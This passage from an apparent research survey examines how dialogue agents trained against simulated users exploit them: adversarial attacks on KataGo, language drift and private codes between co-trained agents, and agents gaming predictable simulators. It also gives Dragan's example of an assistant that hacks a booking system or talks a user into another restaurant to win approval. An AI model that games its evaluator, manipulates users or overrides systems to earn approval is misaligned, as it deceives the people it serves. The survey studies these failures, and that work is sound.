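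For partner models, the commenter's reply depends on human updates arriving during training, but developers often freeze the simulator before the agent starts training. Even if people did review conversations during training, they would mostly notice exploits that had already become common. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and a 63% chance of seeing one that occurs in one in 100. The reviewer also has to recognise the exploit, which is easy if the simulated traveller recites its instructions but hard if it only agrees a little too often.

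### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Experiments with game-playing programs test whether a learner can beat a strong opponent that doesn't change. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Adam Gleave described training agents only to defeat one particular opponent, rather than to play a game such as sumo well. This was often easy, and the winning agents could look silly while exploiting a flaw in the opponent.

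The opponents in that work played worse than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it learn only from its own moves, much as a dialogue agent learns from conversations with a frozen simulator. When looking ahead, the attacker could also use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's likely moves, an advantage that dialogue agents usually lack.

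The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented harmful passes, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the corrected version of KataGo produced a different exploit. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much it searches), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Amateurs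 can beat the attacker, so its wins against KataGo come from an exploit rather than from general skill at Go.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker eventually won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the hardened program, the attacker won 47% of games in which the program used 4,096 visits.

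Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's ongoing training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each program.

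| Go program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Undefended KataGo | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
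| Program after nine rounds | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program used 4,096 visits. Stopping any one known attack also took little computing. But a newly trained attacker found a variation, sometimes with about a twentieth of the computing that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine rounds, producing attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

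In the discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer suggests that KataGo struggles with ring-shaped groups because they are rare in its self-play games and vary enormously in size, shape and surroundings. KataGo doesn't generalise well from ordinary fights to these groups, or from one kind of ring to another. An attacker needs only one variation that works and has little reason to look for others. Partner models fitted to recorded conversations similarly generalise poorly to kinds of conversation that are rare in the recordings.

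This is why success against an old attack is weak evidence. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined two kinds of neural network and cut the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 existing games, without training a new attacker against their network. Ordinary playing strength is also weak evidence. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents that performed about equally well against other agents differed by 28 points against a learner trained to beat them, although each defence faced only one such training run. Likewise, two simulators whose replies are equally realistic on average may differ greatly in how easily an agent can exploit them.

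Training against a varied population of opponents may help. In the fighting-game experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with two-player methods of this kind were harder for a new attacker to beat than a policy trained in the single-player game. But human players could still beat the evaluated policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

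### From Go to conversation

In some ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than a simulated conversation partner. A Go player has a limited set of legal moves, whereas a dialogue agent can write any message. Because one player's gain in Go is the other's loss, KataGo's training already rewarded it for resisting opponents. A simulator fitted to recorded conversations gets no such training. KataGo is also far better than people at Go, while no simulator is better than people at responding like people.

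The Go results probably overstate the risk in ordinary dialogue training for other reasons too. The attacker could earn reward only by beating KataGo, and it played too badly to win without an exploit. A dialogue agent can often earn its reward by serving the customer well. The ring attack also took about 2,200 GPU-days and a curriculum of gradually stronger opponents. Training a competent language model on 33,000 conversations with a KL penalty is a much weaker search for exploits. The experiments are good evidence that exploits exist in very capable fixed models and that an intensive search can find them, but they don't measure how often ordinary training would find them.

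The Go results also give some support to cross-simulator tests. Without further training, the attacker that nearly always beat KataGo won only 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A drop that large between simulators would expose an exploit. But further training adapted the attack to the vision-transformer program, and a human expert who studied the attacker's games learned to beat Leela Zero with the same strategy. The programs shared the weakness, even though the attacker's exact moves seldom worked on other programs. Simulators built on similar language models might share weaknesses too.

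Defending a partner model also differs from defending a Go program, which should never lose to a foolish strategy, because a partner model should give in whenever a person would. If a developer makes a simulated customer resist every sales pitch, the agent learns to deal with a customer unlike any real one, and may give up on persuasion that would have been honest and useful.

### An agent that is unsure what the person wants

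Another approach changes the agent's goal. In an assistance game, the agent and the person share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them by observing what the person says and does. Approval is then evidence about the person's wishes and has no value in itself. If a certain wording would make any customer say "that's fine", the agent learns nothing from the reply and so gains nothing by using that wording.

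This answers the argument about evaluators only if the agent knows how people's replies depend on what they want. That knowledge is itself a model of people and can be wrong. Suppose half of all customers want a later flight, and the agent can ask about it neutrally or with a leading question. Its model correctly predicts that the neutral question gets a truthful answer 85% of the time, but wrongly predicts 90% for the leading question, so the agent asks the leading one. Customers who want the later flight do say yes 90% of the time, but 60% of those who don't want it also say yes, out of politeness. The agent therefore acts on the customer's real wishes only 65% of the time, compared with 85% if it had asked the neutral question. The agent wasn't trying to win approval; it chose the worse question because its model overestimated how reliable the answer would be.

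More conversations might not reveal the mistake. Those real customers say yes to the leading question 75% of the time overall. The agent's model predicts the same figure if about 81% of customers want the later flight. The agent can't tell polite customers from satisfied ones by their replies alone, so it needs other evidence, such as how many people later cancel.

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recommended that models keep a full range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one, and described a similar limit to what this uncertainty can fix. It helps when the feedback leaves a question open. For example, if people liked answers with a few emojis or a little persuasion, an uncertain agent wouldn't conclude that they want as much as possible. But if the feedback is systematically biased, the agent will still draw badly wrong conclusions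 from it.

Language models have learned a great deal about what people want, so asking one could provide a better model of people. Dragan considered this approach promising but unreliable at the time. In one example, a model asked to explain its answer rejected the idea of making people falsely believe they were happy, but it endorsed the idea when asked for only a yes or no. A role-playing simulator draws on the same knowledge, so its replies may also depend on small changes of wording.

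Dragan illustrates biased feedback with a fully booked restaurant. A user asks an assistant for a table, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only the confirmation and gives a thumbs up. In another version, the assistant talks the user into wanting a different restaurant without mentioning that the first one is full, and the user approves again. A perfectly accurate simulation of that user would also approve both times, so an agent trained to get the simulation's approval would learn to do the same to real people.

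## When agent and partner model learn together

The partner models described so far stay fixed while the agent trains. Developers can also train the partner model alongside the agent, changing p_sim as well as π, and reward both when the conversation succeeds. The partner model then learns to give whatever replies earn the reward, whether or not a person would give them. As a result, training can raise the reward by making the partner model less like a person, as well as by exploiting errors the partner model already has.

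A reward for joint success doesn't favour English over any other code that works equally well. Suppose an agent has ten possible messages, and the simulated customer has learned what each one means. If both programs shuffle the meanings in the same way, so that "your flight is booked" asks for the reservation number, every conversation ends as it did before. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, such codes that earn the same reward, and a real customer understands only one of them. Programs that start with English gain nothing by switching to an equally good code, but if another code works slightly better than their imperfect English, training moves them towards it.

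### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to negotiate. Two players exchange messages to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points in total. At the end, both players state the deal they think they made, and both score zero if the statements differ. After ten turns they may give up, which also scores zero.

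The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The imitation model wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily, so they trained it further by reinforcement learning in negotiations with a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the messages diverged from human language. They therefore kept the partner fixed and made one update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates.

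This kept the language readable, but the agent's gains didn't carry over to people. Lewis and colleagues also tested agents that planned ahead by drafting ten candidate messages, simulating five continuations of each and sending the most promising message.

| Agent | Average score against the imitation model | Average score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
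| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The paper's introduction states that agents trained by reinforcement learning also did better than imitation-trained agents when negotiating with people. Without planning, this held only for negotiations that ended in a deal, where the average score rose from 6.2 to 6.4. People often chose to get no points rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and the imitation model didn't capture this. The agents trained by reinforcement learning tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the model than on people. The next section covers this kind of exploitation of a fixed partner.

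Another learned tactic did work on a person. In one negotiation, an agent that valued only the hats first asked for the books as well, then "conceded" them and took both hats for a full 10 points. Feigning interest is closer to manipulation than to an exploit, because it doesn't depend on an error in the partner model.

### Three forms of language drift

Researchers call this divergence from human language *language drift*. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured it in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* by connecting two translation programs. A sender translates French captions into English, and a receiver translates the sender's English into German. The reward depends only on the German. Each caption also has a correct English version, so they could track the sender's English with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

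Training the sender and receiver together raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Training only the receiver, with the sender frozen, still raised the German score to 22.37, so about three-quarters of the improvement required no change to the sender's English.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three forms of drift, one of which is structural drift, a loss of grammar and fluency. One of Lee and colleagues' senders described an old man in a black jacket as "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" five more times. The receiver still produced the German for "older man". The underlying pressure, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes it, is that joint training rewards agents for passing on only the distinctions their partners need, and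 a receiver that already writes good German can do without much English grammar.

Semantic drift changes what words mean. Another sender came to write "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose English version contained "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the new meaning must have arisen while the programs trained together.

In pragmatic drift, a message can be fluent and true, yet only the partner that trained with the speaker interprets it as intended. Lazaridou and colleagues used a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener picks the scene. In one round the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the co-trained listener chose correctly. The phrase had evidently come to mean something more, perhaps a yellow hat or even the brightness of the image.

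The researchers compared several ways of training the speaker, each with a listener that learned alongside it:

| Speaker | Success with co-trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only to write captions | 77% | 78% |
| Learned only from the game, with no human text | 98% | 50% |
| Learned captions, then the game | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Learned to choose among 20 drafts from a frozen caption writer | 83% | 86% |

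Guessing would give a success rate of 50%. The KL penalty reduced the drift, but people still understood the speaker trained with it less well than one that had never trained on the game. The best method here used the reward only to choose among the caption writer's drafts, not to train the caption writer.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when the speaker only chooses among well-formed sentences. In a further test, the speaker could choose only captions that people had written for the correct scene, so neither grammar nor literal meaning could drift. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the co-trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed how both programs processed the images, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. A developer who read these messages would find nothing wrong with them, and would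 see the drift only when someone other than the training partner had to act on them.

A fixed listener can't adapt to the speaker, which removes one way such private meanings can develop. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. When paired with people, the speaker with the KL penalty improved from 69% to 75%. The best speaker went from 86% to 87%, and one trained on captions and the game together fell from 71% to 68%. With 400 human judgements per speaker, changes of one to three points could easily be due to chance.

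### Keeping the language human

The most direct remedy is to keep training on human text, as Lewis and colleagues did. A general version adds two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce:

total loss = task loss + α · loss on human text.

The weight α sets how strongly the human text keeps the language from drifting. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tested different weights in the translation game. With α at 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points, but the English still drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but the German score ended 0.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively, than with their own method.

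That method, seeded iterated learning, borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. It starts with a sender trained on human text, called the student, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and copy the receiver too.
2. Train the teacher and the copied receiver together on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples, and briefly train the student to imitate them.
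4. Freeze the student, and train the original receiver to understand its new messages.

The idea is that a student with little time to learn picks up the teacher's regular habits before its odd ones, and the results support this. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle early and continued with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated quickly. The length of the second step also matters, at least in a simpler signalling game they tested. If it is too short, the agents learn little about the task, and if it is too long, the student imitates a teacher that has already drifted.

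Over the full training run, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its starting level, though messages with rare words still drifted.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, found weaknesses in both remedies. With human text mixed into training, the English stayed stable for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. A larger α only delayed the collapse. At the same point, the two losses began to push the sender's parameters in opposing directions, possibly because the human text came from talks and the task used image captions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but made the sender worse at predicting what people would write. The researchers then combined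 the methods by training each teacher on human text as well as the task. This gave the best English score with no late collapse, but the sender still predicted human translations less well than one trained with human text throughout.

Lee and colleagues instead gave the sender extra reward for English that a language model rated as probable, and for English that helped another model pick out the captioned image. They needed the image reward because a fluent sentence can still mean the wrong thing. With a language model trained on image captions, the English score recovered to 26.24 and the German score reached 27.86, higher than without the extra rewards.

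None of these translation experiments put a person in the receiver's place. They show that training can limit how much grammar is lost and how much word meanings change, but BLEU can't detect a private meaning that the agents attach to a correct sentence.

### Cooperation without conversation

Partners can also settle on conventions about actions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two players put onions in pots, wait for the soup and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The players don't converse, so the experiment is evidence about coordination rather than language.

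Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Others practiced with copies of themselves at first, then trained with a model cloned from recorded games between people. The researchers had about 16 of these games for each kitchen layout and used about half to make this clone. They made a second clone from the rest and first tested all the agents with it. Agents that had trained only with other agents did very well with their own kind but much worse with the second clone. In that test, agents that had trained with the first clone did considerably better.

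Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both alternatives in three of the five layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the other agents' habits. In one ring-shaped kitchen, for example, those agents acted as if everyone would walk in a particular direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

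Training against copies has produced very strong players of competitive games, and Carroll and colleagues explain why cooperation is different. A competitive agent prepares for its opponent's best move, so an opponent's mistake can only help it. A cooperative agent relies on its partner's best move, so a mistake or merely a different habit can ruin the plan. (The competitive guarantee assumes near-perfect play, which the attacks on KataGo showed it lacks.)

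The clone may instead have helped because it behaved more randomly, which prepared the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since training with a varied population hadn't helped much, but they didn't rule it out. In two layouts, the clones also imitated people poorly, and an agent that planned with one clone got stuck in loops when it played with the other. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared the clones' games with the human recordings and found that the clones didn't cover the full range of human play.

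### Joint training of agents and user simulators

In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) used joint training to improve a customer-service simulator that had learned from limited recordings. They first trained the agent and the simulator on about 10,400 human dialogues about services such as hotel booking, then continued with reinforcement learning. Training only the agent this way raised task success from 58.0% to 70.3%, and training both raised it to 73.0%.

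Those figures come from conversations between the two trained programs, so some of the last 2.7 points may have come from the simulated user becoming easier to serve. On recorded human dialogues, the jointly trained agent succeeded 73.5% of the time, up from 66.7% before reinforcement learning. This is better evidence that the agent improved, although recorded users can't react to what a new agent says. The reward applied to choices such as asking for a hotel's area, rather than to individual words, which probably reduced the risk of language drift.

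In *Offline-to-Online Co-Evolutional User Simulator and Dialogue System*, Chi, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) updated both programs at the same time, word by word, so each had to learn from a partner that kept changing. To keep training stable, they discarded conversations with long stretches of meaningless repetition and penalised words that the models considered improbable. The two programs' success rate with each other rose from 70.5% to 82.6%. These safeguards catch broken text, but they would not catch a fluent message such as "Mike has a hat".

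*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) uses a different filter. It trains a group of language models on a shared reward, but first identifies sequences of actions that reliably succeed, so that the models don't learn from lucky guesses. A private code could still pass this filter, because it succeeds reliably between the agents that share it.

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to read the conversations and edit the simulated user during training, for example by changing the rules for what the user reveals and when. The simulator earns no reward, so it has no direct incentive to develop a code with the dialogue agent. Overall scores on three benchmarks were 14.7–15.0% higher than with the strongest earlier method, but the coding agent could also change the rewards and training settings, so the gain isn't due to the simulator alone. The paper also cites a 2026 method by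 Yu and colleagues that trains the simulated user jointly with the dialogue agent, to stop the agent from overfitting to one fixed pattern of behaviour.

Today's language models start with far better English than the networks in the early experiments, but their language can still drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied single models that learned from automatically checked answers. On tasks new to the model, reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised training did. Copies of the same model trained with different random seeds also became less intelligible to each other. The experiment included no partner model, so it doesn't test whether joint training would produce a shared code.

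The same paper proves that limiting drift also limits the reward a model can expect. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, constraints on the English improved the German. These results are compatible, because a constraint may rule out the best possible code and still lead training to a better one than it would have reached without the constraint.

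## How agents exploit a fixed simulator's predictable replies

Freezing the simulator prevents it and the agent from developing a private code together. But the simulator's patterns of reply also stay fixed, and an agent trained on thousands of conversations with it can come to depend on them.

### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from March 2026, measured these habits by putting people in the simulator's place. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They worked from the instructions a simulator would normally receive, and all of them talked to the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers, and combined six comparisons with people into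 an index from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + outcomes + ratings) / 6.

The first four terms compare how often customers do certain things, such as sending very short messages or expressing doubt. If simulated customers do something at rate M and people do it at rate H, the similarity is

100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so the similarity is about 48. The outcomes term compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the ratings term compares what customers reported in a survey afterwards.

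The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. The gap was widest in style, where no simulator scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2 overall, below the best general-purpose models.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
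|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When an agent's reward depends on a database, complete information from the customer helps it much more than politeness does. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode, had to supply a user ID when the lookup failed, and wasn't sure which order the purifier was in. That conversation took eight turns. With GPT-4o playing the customer, it took three, and GPT-4o confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single sentence.

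Simulated customers also tend to go along with mistakes. In an airline task, the agent told a customer simulated by GPT-4o that the reservation the customer had named wasn't the New York to Chicago trip. The customer admitted that it didn't know the right number, but told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The person who played the customer in the same task twice replied "Wrong reservation". The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Still, a customer who readily approves things lets an agent skip finding out what the customer meant.

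The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It was lower with the fine-tuned ones, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following rather than to realism. The study didn't train the agent against any of the simulators, so these results aren't evidence of exploitation. They show that e(π), the simulator's error for a policy, can exceed 14 percentage points before training has begun to favour errors.

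Asking a simulator to act more like a person did not fix this. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It then put 38% of what it had to say into its first two messages, down from 43% and closer to the 32% for people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

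The index is a limited guide to how exploitable a simulator is. Much of it is based on matching words, and the people were playing a role, with no trip or refund of their own at stake. More importantly, it covers only replies to one agent's ordinary messages, so a simulator could score well and still respond very wrongly to a message that only a trained agent would send.

### Training with a nearly deterministic customer

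*LOGIGEN*, also from March 2026, reports an experiment on training an agent with a very predictable simulated customer. The researchers varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. Temperature T raises the probability of each candidate word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model would begin its reply to an offer with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. At 0.1, the ratio of 1.5 to 1 becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the simulated customer says yes 98% of the time.

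The researchers trained two agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of their own customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The simulator ran at temperature 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. During training, they repeatedly tested both agents on τ²-bench, with customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2 and by GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

The low-temperature agent earned more reward in training, and sooner. Its scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high to the end, but its retail score with GPT-4.1 peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent earned less in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. A developer who looked only at conversations with the training simulator would have wrongly chosen the low-temperature agent.

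The retail score declined only late in training. The paper's main training runs used batches of 64, with eight conversations per task and no KL penalty. If this experiment used the same settings and a batch means 64 tasks, the score peaked after more than 300,000 conversations. Zhao and colleagues used about 33,000 for each of their models, so a run as long as theirs would have ended long before the decline.

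A flawed reward can't easily explain the result. The main reward in *LOGIGEN* compares the final database with the correct one and gives partial credit for getting closer. The database rejects bookings that break its coded rules, and no language model scores the conversation. Such checks do miss things that customers care about. In the Sim2Real study, people considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. But τ²-bench scored the agent the same way with both simulators, so the difference between the two curves must come from the customers' replies.

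A database check prevents an agent from earning reward by merely sounding successful, but the agent can still reach the correct database state in a way that wouldn't work with people. In one of the paper's example tasks, a simulated executive wants a backup flight and a backup hotel, but its instructions tell it not to mention the hotel until the agent summarises the bookings and offers further help. An agent that ends every booking with a summary and an offer will reliably hear about the hotel, and would learn that one routine question always uncovers whatever the customer has left out. Asking is good service with real customers too, but a forgetful person might say "no, that's all" and remember the hotel the next day.

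The paper's headline result calls for some caution for the same reason. Its best model completed 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same simulator it had trained with. The score may well be sound, because training used temperature 1.0, the setting that held up with GPT-4.1 in the experiment. But the paper's table compares this score with several other models' scores with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

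### Telling an exploit from overfitting

*LOGIGEN* attributes the low-temperature agent's decline to exploitation, such as phrasing questions so that DeepSeek-V3.2 gives favourable answers. The paper bases this on the shape of the curves and prints no conversations in which the agent does it.

Overfitting could produce the same curves. A customer who responds almost identically every time is easier to learn to serve, so we would expect higher training reward even if the agent learned no tricks. The later decline could be forgetting. If the simulated customer always supplies the order number when asked, the agent gets no practice with customers who can't find it, and further training may weaken any ability it had to help them. Such an agent would do worse with GPT-4.1 even if it had never benefited from an error in DeepSeek-V3.2.

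There is also reason to suspect some exploitation. Suppose the model's probabilities match people's exactly, so that 60% of real customers would accept the offer in the example above. At temperature 0.1, the simulated customer accepts it 98% of the time. The temperature setting alone creates this 38-point error, and an agent that comes to rely on the offer earns reward from it. The agent can do this without any peculiar wording, by favouring messages to which the most common human reply is helpful.

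Raising the simulator's temperature gives the agent more varied customers to practise with and also makes a favourable reply less certain. The high-temperature agent's better results therefore don't show which of these effects was responsible.

Conversations from before and after the peak could decide it:

| What to check | If the agent overfitted | If the agent found an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations with GPT-4.1 go wrong | After a kind of reply that DeepSeek-V3.2 seldom gave | Just after a message that reliably won DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation |
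| What DeepSeek-V3.2 reveals or approves | Roughly what a person would | Things a person would hold back or question |
| Rewording the agent's message without changing its meaning | Makes little difference | May end the cooperation |
| Giving people the same history and message | They reply much as DeepSeek-V3.2 did | They reply differently |

Comparing the simulator's replies with people's is the decisive check, because an exploit depends on a difference between them. It also takes the most work, since many people would have to answer the same message before a difference between how often they and the simulator cooperate became clear. The other checks take little work and would narrow down which messages to show people. Searching for phrases that became much more common after step 600 would be a sensible start.

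*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* describes particular tricks found by reading the models' outputs, such as putting several alternative lines in parentheses within one reply, although these models were exploiting a judge rather than a simulated user. A falling curve alone would show that something had stopped working, but not what the model was doing.

### The cross-simulator test

Testing the agent with GPT-4.1 is an example of a cross-simulator test, in which a simulator that took no part in training plays the customer. A careful version has six steps:

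1. Choose one or more test simulators before training starts, preferably ones built differently from the training simulator.
2. Give every simulator the same tasks, hidden instructions and scoring, so that only the customer's replies differ.
3. Test the untrained agent with all of them, because some simulated customers are harder to serve than others.
4. Save copies of the agent throughout training, and test each copy with every simulator, several times per task.
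5. Look for the point at which the score with the training simulator keeps rising, or holds, while the other scores fall.
6. Read conversations from either side of that point.

To see what this measures, let A be the training simulator and B the test simulator. Each score is the agent's real performance plus that simulator's error, so the drop from one to the other is

J_A(π) − J_B(π) = e_A(π) − e_B(π).

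The agent's real performance cancels out of the difference between its scores with A and B. A large drop can therefore mean that A overstates the agent's performance, or that B is harder to serve than people are. If there is no drop, the two errors are equal, but they may not be zero.

### What earlier cross-simulator tests found

The method dates from 2005, when Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues objected in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers were testing agents with the same simulated users they had trained them on. They built three simulated users from the same 697 recorded conversations with travel-booking systems and trained an agent with each. The agents had to obtain and confirm four details of a flight. They gained 25 points for each detail obtained and another 25 for each confirmed, and lost a point per action.

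The simplest simulator, the bigram model, chose its reply based only on the system's last action. The agent trained with it scored 129.9 when tested with the same simulator, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system. The agent's score fell to 62.9 when it was tested with the most sophisticated simulator.

Schatzmann and colleagues then found that the agent had learned an exploit. In many situations it just repeated a detail, as in "flying to London", and waited for the simulated customer to confirm it. The bigram model had learned from recordings in which customers answered turns that included such a remark, but it couldn't learn that the remark alone often gets no answer, so it kept replying. The more sophisticated simulator often gave no reply, and the agent wasted turn after turn.

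The same analysis revealed an error that the cross-simulator test did not detect. All three agents opened by asking for all four details at once. On average they requested over 90% of the missing details at every point, whereas the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have misheard, given answers that the speech recogniser garbled, or hung up. None of the three simulators modelled these problems, so asking for everything at once looked efficient with all three.

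In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained restaurant-finding agents with either a rule-based simulator or a neural network that had learned from recorded conversations. They also tested the agents with people.

| Training simulator | Average success with the rule-based simulator | Average success with the neural simulator |
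|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural | 94.0% | 96.6% |

Those figures are for agents trained on 4,000 conversations. After 1,000, the agents trained with the neural simulator did slightly worse with it (95.4%) but better with the rule-based one (97.3%) than they did after 4,000. This milder version of the pattern in *LOGIGEN* appeared in all five repetitions. Kreyssig and colleagues likewise suggested that the agents might be learning to exploit the simulator's shortcomings.

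They then chose two agents from each kind of training, one that had done best with each simulator, and had people hold 250 conversations with each agent. In both pairs, the agent that had done best with the unfamiliar simulator also succeeded more often with people (93.4% against 91.8%, and 90.0% against 88.5%), but differences that small could easily be chance with so few conversations. The agent that succeeded in 90.0% of its conversations with people had succeeded in only 71.5% with the neural simulator. People had easier goals, since a suitable restaurant always existed, but the comparison suggests that a poor score with an unfamiliar simulator can greatly exaggerate how badly an agent will serve people.

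A larger comparison supports using the test to rank agents. Shi, Qian and colleagues built six simulated restaurant customers and trained an agent with each (*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, 2019). Hand-written rules chose what the customer's next reply should convey in three simulators, and a model learned to choose this from recordings in the other three. The researchers ran 200 conversations between each agent and each simulator, then had 100 people try each agent. In the people's ratings, a partly solved problem counted as half a solved one.

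| Training simulator | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Problems solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, template sentences | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
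| Learned end to end | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

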